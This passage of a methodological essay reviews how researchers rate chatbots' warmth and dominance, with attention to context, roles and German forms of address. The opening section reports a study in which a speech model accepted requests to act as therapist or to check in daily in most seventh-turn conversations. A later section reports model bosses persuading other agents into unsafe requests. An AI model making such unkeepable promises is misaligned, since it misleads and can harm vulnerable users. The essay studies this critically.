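A warm reply may also contain a promise that the model can't keep. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI speech model with 38 scripted conversations about problems such as depression, self-harm and bereavement. The user revealed more over six turns and made a request in the seventh. In half the scripts the user asked for a lasting presence ("check in on me every day"), and in the other half for a role ("be my therapist"). Each script ran once with spoken replies and once with text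 only.

GPT-4o gave the text of every reply three scores. Warmth ran from 0 to 3, and the other two were yes or no. Parasocial commitment meant promising continuing availability or an enduring relationship, and role claim meant accepting a position such as therapist, friend or partner.

Warmth rose gradually over the conversation. The other two scores stayed near zero for the first three turns, rose a little at the sixth and jumped at the seventh, when the model accepted the request in 63% of the text conversations and 58% of the spoken ones. Someone who tracked only warmth would have missed that jump.

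The three scales overlap. The top level of warmth is "highly intimate / parasocial", with "I'll be your friend" as an example, so one sentence can raise all three scores. GPT-4o also gave all three scores in a single answer with a single reason, which makes it easy for one score to influence another. At the seventh turn, commitment and role claim had identical rates in both versions, which suggests that GPT-4o may hardly have distinguished them. No human checked the commitment or role-claim scores. Two people rated the warmth of the voice in 30 recordings, but their agreement was poor (ICC = 0.13).

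A better warmth scale would leave promises out of its definition, so that a message like "I can't be your therapist, but I'm so glad you told me, and I'll help you find one" could get the top score.

### Motives

The psychologists Horowitz, Wilson and colleagues make a more basic objection in *How Interpersonal Motives Clarify the Meaning of Interpersonal Behavior* (2006). They argue that an act has no definite place on the circumplex until we know the motive behind it. When a wife tells her husband "Let's straighten up before we go out," she may want to do something together, which would make the remark mainly communal. Or she may want to get him to tidy up, which would make it mainly agentic. The couple may disagree about which she meant. Advice is similarly ambiguous, since it can be an attempt to help, to control or to show off.

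Their theory also redefines the complement of an act as the response that would satisfy the motive behind it. Someone who describes a problem because they feel alone wants sympathy, and someone who feels powerless may want advice. Either person would find the wrong response frustrating, even if it were given warmly.

Horowitz and colleagues also put indifference, not hostility, at the cold end of communion. In their view, hostility usually means that someone has frustrated an important motive. This supports using "distant" as the bottom anchor when rating chatbots and treating hostility separately.

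In an experiment by Shechtman, students discussed by computer which objects would best help them survive in a desert. Their partner's messages came from a script that was either domineering ("Put it higher") or tentative. Assertive students with a domineering partner made more than six times as many hostile comments as students in any other condition. But when students believed that their partner was a computer program, they rarely made hostile comments, even if the program was domineering. *Interpersonal And Non-Interpersonal Interactions, Interpersonal Motives, And The Effects Of Frustrated Motives* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2006) reports on similar text discussions with 129 students.

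The students may have reacted differently because they saw no motive behind a program's orders. If so, a rater who thinks a person wrote a message could place it differently from one who knows a chatbot did, so researchers should tell all raters the same thing about who wrote it. People may also react more strongly to today's chatbots, which write far more like people than a program from the early 2000s did. Another weakness of the script is that it changed the partner's certainty along with the partner's dominance. The tentative version said a flashlight "may be" reliable, while the domineering one said it was the only reliable signal at night.

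For chatbot ratings, the objection is only partly convincing, because the scores describe only how a message comes across. But readers also guess at a message's purpose, and their guesses can differ. One rater may find "I missed you! Shall we talk for a while?" affectionate, while another may see a company trying to keep a subscriber. An average would hide this difference, so it would be better to ask raters what they think the message is for and report the scores separately for each answer.

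### Which scales to add

One reply to these complaints is that the circumplex is meant to describe how people position themselves towards each other, not the whole of style, so it needn't cover jokes or sentence length. Horowitz and colleagues call the two dimensions an adequate "first approximation" and accept that more dimensions would add nuance.

Research on language supports agency and communion as a good start, but these two axes don't cover even all interpersonal behaviour. *Interpersonal Lexicon* analysed hundreds of verbs for the ways people treat each other, partly through ratings that 200 people gave of themselves and others. The two main factors roughly matched the circumplex, but other analyses found clusters of interpersonal meaning that it doesn't contain.

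Extra scales can capture some of what the two scores miss. In health care, *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) rates chatbots' replies on three qualities. Sensitivity, which covers empathy and making the patient feel safe, is close to communion. The other two split agency into structuring, which means organising the conversation and getting the essential information, and non-intrusiveness, which means protecting the patient's autonomy and involving them in decisions. A good doctor does both, leading the conversation but letting the patient choose the treatment. A single agency score might give a middling rating both to that doctor and to one who does neither.

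| What the two axes miss | Added measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Word count | Only the message |
| Formality and humour | A scale for each | Only the message |
| Candour | Whether the reply mentions the main problem | A list of known problems |
| Honest doubt | Stated confidence, compared with accuracy | Many answers and a key |
| Ability | Competence, scored separately from agency | Someone who knows the subject |
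| Flattery | Whether the answer changes to suit the user | The same question with and without the user's belief |
| Promises and roles | A yes-or-no question for each | The message and the user's last turn |
| Leading the talk or making the decision | Structuring and non-intrusiveness | The conversation so far |
| Apparent motive | A question about the message's purpose | Several raters and the setting |

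Few projects need every row. A help desk should probably add accuracy and candour before humour, and a companion app needs the question about promises. Pielage and colleagues' software can take any number of axes, but each axis adds a rating step to every message and needs its own instructions and test against human ratings.

Before adding a new scale, a researcher can check whether it measures anything that agency and communion don't. Suppose the scale has a reliability of 0.70, so 70% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between messages. If agency and communion together predict 65% of the variation, only about 5% reflects real differences that they miss. If they predict 20%, about 50% does, and the scale is worth keeping. The trial messages have to include flattering and honest replies that are equally warm, or the new scale will look redundant even if it isn't.

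## How context changes both the behaviour and its rating

If a user asks "How should I fold this?" and a chatbot answers "Do it this way", the reply is helpful and mildly dominant. If the user has just written "I'd rather fold it my own way", the same reply overrides an objection, and most readers would find it colder and more domineering. A rater who sees only the reply can't tell which case it came from. The Antwerp annotators had this problem with isolated Dutch sentences.

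Context also changes what a chatbot writes. It might answer a question with "Do it this way" and an objection with "Sure, your way works too." So when average scores differ between two kinds of conversation, the chatbot may have behaved differently, readers may have interpreted similar words differently, or both.

A researcher can separate context's effect on a chatbot's replies from its effect on their ratings by swapping replies between contexts. Suppose the replies average 3 for communion after friendly questions and 0 after complaints, on a scale from −5 to 5. Replies such as "I'll look into that now" make sense after either, so new raters can score them in both contexts.

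| | Shown after a friendly question | Shown after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Replies written to friendly questions | 3 | 1 |
| Replies written to complaints | 2 | 0 |

In this invented example, changing only the context (moving along a row) lowers the score by 2 points, and changing only the words (moving down a column) lowers it by 1. Two thirds of the apparent change in the chatbot's warmth therefore comes from readers rating the same words differently in a different context.

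### One personality, four tasks

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave a chatbot the same personality instructions in different conversations, always with another chatbot that had no personality instructions. Each instruction set one Big Five trait high or low. These traits are not the circumplex axes. For example, the adjectives for high extraversion include both "sociable" and "assertive".

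| Task | What the chatbot had to do | Difference between high and low traits, as scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-breaking | Answer three casual questions | Strong |
| Negotiation | Get a refund from a seller who wants a bad review removed | Weaker |
| Group decision | Agree on the order in which to save five artworks from a fire | Strong |
| Empathy | Comfort someone, for instance after a failed exam | Weaker |

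The language model that gave these scores read whole conversations, and its instructions described the task. Han and colleagues also used a word-counting program and a classifier that scored single utterances, neither of which took context into account. The classifier's scores also separated the traits most clearly in ice-breaking and less clearly in negotiation, but they showed only weak differences in the group decision.

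The language model may have done better there because it understood the task well enough to recognise that giving way on a ranking is agreeable, even in the plainest words. But the model also had more text to judge than the classifier, and the task description may have indicated what to expect. The study had no human raters who could resolve this. Rerunning the same language model without the task description would at least show how much the description contributed.

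The share of positive emotion words barely changed across the four tasks, staying at 10.3% or 10.4% for the agreeable chatbots and 4.6% or 4.7% for the disagreeable ones. That is odd, because the negotiations scored as negative and the ice-breaking as cheerful on a separate measure of emotional tone. Either the word list doesn't capture this difference in tone or the counts need checking.

The instructions affected decisions as well as wording. By the end of the negotiation, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of their refund, compared with less than 10% for disagreeable ones. Extraverted chatbots reached agreement more often than introverted ones in the group decision (80% compared with 40%) but less often in the negotiation (10% compared with 20%). All the agreement rates are multiples of ten, so each condition may have had only ten conversations, and the difference in the negotiation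 could be a single conversation.

Han and colleagues conclude that the chatbots adapted to the situation much as people do. The results are compatible with that, but no people did the same tasks for comparison. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), language models adapt their politeness less than people do. In positive situations, people use less distancing politeness, the kind that avoids imposing on someone, but language models keep using it.

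### What users choose

Users may want a chatbot's manner to change with the task. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, each from 1 to 5. Participants set all eight before a conversation and could then move one slider after each of six turns. The table shows the largest groups of final settings and the qualities that averaged at least 3.5 in each group.

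| Task | Topic | Qualities set high | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Stress before a deadline | Serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness | 46.7% |
| Informational | Stress before a deadline | Serviceability only | 38.3% |
| Emotional | A nightmare about a giant talking sandwich | Serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency | 58.3% |
| Appraisal | Leading a team with one idle member | Serviceability, decency | 58.3% |

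People in every group wanted a chatbot high in serviceability, which is roughly helpfulness, but no group wanted one high in subservience, the slider closest to low agency. Participants also wanted more engagement when discussing a nightmare than when discussing a team, so one fixed target on the circumplex would probably suit some tasks better than others.

The slider settings show what participants wanted, though, and nobody rated the replies. A quarter of the participants said moving the sliders made little difference. The tasks also overlapped, because the "informational" one asked people to talk about feeling overwhelmed and sleeping badly. The paper is inconsistent about how people reached their final settings in that task. The results section classifies 63.3% of them as explorers who kept experimenting, while the discussion describes most as settling early and making small changes.

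### Bosses and subordinates

A chatbot's role is another part of the context. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, reported that models given professional roles reproduce human power relations. The article describes experiments by Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*

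The researchers chose 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and filled them with personas from a large collection. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs they checked. Six language models then played both sides of conversations of up to 15 turns.

Earlier research on groups of people found that leaders say "we" more and "I" less than others do. Four of the six models showed the same pattern. The table lists results for low-status speakers first, then high-status speakers.

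| Model | "I" words | "We" words | Persuaded the other speaker | Got the other speaker to fulfil an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32%, 1.66% | 2.94%, 3.66% | 19.5%, 23.2% | 6.1%, 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.15%, 0.77% | 3.15%, 3.71% | 15.7%, 18.2% | 5.2%, 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08%, 2.02% | 3.91%, 4.07% | 20.5%, 26.6% | 7.0%, 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23%, 0.23% | 0.80%, 0.79% | 25.0%, 30.9% | 8.1%, 11.5% |

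Vijjini and colleagues also measured how closely speakers matched each other's use of eight kinds of common words, such as articles and prepositions. People of lower status usually adapt more, but in the models the difference between bosses and subordinates was small and could be due to chance.

The pronoun results show a change in behaviour, since the same model writes differently when it plays the boss. The persuasion results are harder to interpret. Each conversation opened with two turns from a human dialogue, given either to the boss or to the subordinate, and the models wrote the rest. Only the opening was the same, although Dolan describes this as the same argument coming from two speakers. The boss may have argued more forcefully later, or the listener may have given the same words more weight. Fixing all of the persuader's turns would separate these two explanations.

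GPT-5 labelled who had been persuaded and who had complied, and human annotators agreed with about 80% of the labels they checked. If the labels were biased toward bosses getting their way, the errors would widen the gap. Some figures also vary within the paper, such as Qwen's gap in unsafe compliance, which is 3.4 points in the main results and 1.8 in a comparison of model sizes.

None of these measures is a rating of agency. "We" can sound friendly ("We'll get through this") or dominant ("We'll do it my way"), and nobody rated how dominant the bosses' messages sounded. Still, if a role changes a model's pronouns, it may well change the model's position on the circumplex, so a published profile should state the role along with the situations.

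### *Sie* and *du*

The Münster messages are in German and the Antwerp sentences in Dutch, and both languages have more than one word for "you". "Kommen Sie bitte am Dienstag" and "Komm bitte am Dienstag" both mean "Please come on Tuesday", but the first uses the polite form, *Sie*, and the second the familiar form, *du*. A clinic would normally use *Sie* with an adult patient. The familiar form is ordinary from a friend, but from a receptionist it might seem friendly to one patient and disrespectful to another, so its effect on communion depends on who is speaking to whom.

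English translations lose the distinction between the German polite and familiar forms of address. In the long prompts by Pielage and colleagues, the example of extreme dominance uses the polite form ("Nein, Sie machen das so!") and the example of extreme hostility uses the familiar one ("Ich hasse dich!"). A model could treat the pronouns as part of what makes the examples extreme. Swapping the pronouns and rescoring the 109 test messages would show whether it does.

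In *Talking Like One of Us* (2024), people rated a conversation with a humanoid robot as warmer when the robot spoke Low German, a regional language of northern Germany, than when it spoke standard High German. They rated its competence about the same in both languages.

A model's behaviour changes with language too. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 personal dilemmas from an English advice forum, translated into 12 other languages. The models answered either in one of those languages or in English as a "native speaker" of it. Answers written in the other languages were more formal, more concrete and more attentive to the other person's feelings. When the models had to choose an action, they recommended confrontation in 28.8% of cases in the other languages, 32.3% in English as "native speakers" and 34.1% in English without a persona.

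Those choices concern what the user should do, so they don't measure the chatbot's own agency. The style scores came from GPT-4o, which read the foreign-language answers in English translation. A second model's scores showed all five style differences in the same direction, but translation had removed the German distinction between informal *du* and formal *Sie* for both models, and it may have made some answers sound more formal.

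### Whether ratings transfer between languages

The closest evidence comes from models that judge quality or correctness. It gives some reason to worry, though less than the headline figures suggest.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge matching texts in 25 languages. A consistent judge would give a text the same verdict in every language, but the average kappa between languages was only about 0.3. This is partly because the texts were all reference answers, so nearly every verdict should have been "correct". When one verdict is that common, kappa can be low even if the verdicts almost always match. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers. Two languages would then agree about 95% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 means they agreed about 96% of the time.

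Grades were less consistent than yes-or-no verdicts in most of the comparisons. When GPT-4o graded everyday dialogues from 1 to 5 in English, German, Italian and Chinese, its kappa was 0.24. An 11-point scale for agency leaves even more room for disagreement, although many of the differences might be only one point.

The language of the instructions, which was English in the Münster test, has a separate effect on the ratings. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested this with four models and 27 languages, including German. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score for the same texts by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. However, Gemma's scores with the basic English instructions were unusually low, and several other changes to the prompt also raised them, so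 language may not explain the whole rise.

The Münster team tested how well the same size of Gemma 3 rates agency and communion. It is unknown whether German instructions would have improved its ratings, and Mehrabi and colleagues' results suggest that the effect could differ for each of the other models.

German at least has plenty of training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes lower agreement between models and people in Bengali and Odia, and lists work that used a judge in several languages without reporting its reliability. Methods are improving, and *When Languages Disagree* (2026) presents one that made judges more accurate and more consistent across languages. But consistency isn't enough for the circumplex, because the same request may deserve different scores with *du* and with *Sie*.

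### A context test

One could test whether a rater uses context properly by keeping a message the same, changing one part of its context, and comparing the change in the rater's score with the change in people's scores.

| What changes | First version | Second version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous turn | "How should I fold this?" | "I'd rather fold it my own way." | "Do it this way." |
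| Role | Head chef to sous chef | Sous chef to head chef | "This sauce needs more salt." |
| Form of address | "Kommen Sie bitte am Dienstag." | "Komm bitte am Dienstag." | The request |
| Language of the instructions | English | German | The German message and its context |

In the last row, the correct change is zero, because nothing about the message has changed. In the other rows, the correct change is the one found in people's ratings. Intuition is a poor guide, especially for roles, because readers might find an order more dominant from a head chef, who has more authority, or from a sous chef, who is overstepping.

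Suppose people give "Do it this way" an agency score of 6 after the question and 8 after the objection, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | After the question | After the objection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Rater A | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Rater B | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Rater C | 6 | 10 | +4 |

An ordinary accuracy test would favour A because its scores are never more than a point off, even though they don't change with the context. B's scores are 2 points too high both times but change with the context by exactly the right amount, while C's change too much.

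With many messages, a researcher can fit a line:

rater's change = *a* + *b* × people's change

A good rater has an *a* near 0 and a *b* near 1. A *b* near 0 means that the rater ignores context, and a *b* well above 1 means that it exaggerates the effect of context. If *a* is far from 0, the rater's scores change even on messages where people's scores don't.

Noise in the human ratings makes *b* look too small. Suppose ten people rate each version and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The measured change for one message then has an error variance of 1.5² × (1/10 + 1/10) = 0.45. If the true changes have a variance of 1 across messages, even a perfect rater would get a *b* of 1/1.45, or about 0.69. Dividing the measured *b* by 0.69 corrects for this.

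Each person should see only one version of a message, or they will notice what the test is about. Thirty messages for each of the first three rows make 180 items, since each message has two versions. If ten people score each item on both axes, they will give 3,600 scores, which will take 20 hours in total at 20 seconds per score.

For a full translation, the researcher can measure how scores change within each language, because German and English speakers may not attach the same strength to "sehr dominant" and "very dominant". One such change is how far agency falls when "Send it today" becomes "You could send it today". If people's scores fall by 3 points in both languages but the rater's fall by 3 in English and 1 in German, the rater underestimates the effect of the softer wording in German.

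### When context replaces the text

A rater with too little context can misjudge a message. In the validation work for *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a language model labelled the politeness of remarks such as "It was not good." That remark is a plain judgment if the speaker thought the thing was mediocre, but a tactful understatement if they hated it. Without the speaker's opinion, the model took the remarks at face value. Polite wording can mislead a rater in a similar way. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* warns that patients may find a chatbot rejecting or even hostile if it keeps politely referring them elsewhere without helping. Each of those referrals might deserve a friendly score if rated separately.

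A rater given too much context may score its expectations of the writer instead of the message. Told that a head chef wrote "Could you check the sauce?", it might give a high agency score because head chefs are usually in charge. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B associated dialect speakers with words such as "relaxed" and "informal", and speakers of standard German with "organized" and "meticulous". A model used as a rater could carry such associations into its scores if it were told where a writer came from.

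Raters sometimes have to rely on expectations about the situation, because a message like "Okay" contains so little evidence. But the situation shouldn't outweigh clear words, so the context test should include messages that contradict their speakers' roles, such as a timid head chef ("Sorry, would you mind if I tasted that?") and a domineering junior. If a rater moves the timid chef's score towards that of a typical boss, and people don't, the rater is giving the job title more weight than the words.

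How much context raters need depends on what the scores are for. A system that follows a live conversation needs the previous turn, and often a few more. An experiment on whether models become more dominant when they play a boss needs raters who don't know the role, because raters who know it may find the dominance they expect. For the same reason, raters checking whether a persona instruction worked shouldn't know the instruction. For the simulated patient in Münster, raters could see the trainee's last message but not the patient's current state or his role description.

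Hiding the role doesn't always work, since a message may reveal it ("As your doctor, I advise..."). Scoring a sample with and without the context would show how much the context changes the scores. If the scores differ a lot, people can rate the affected messages both ways, which takes much less work than rating every message twice.
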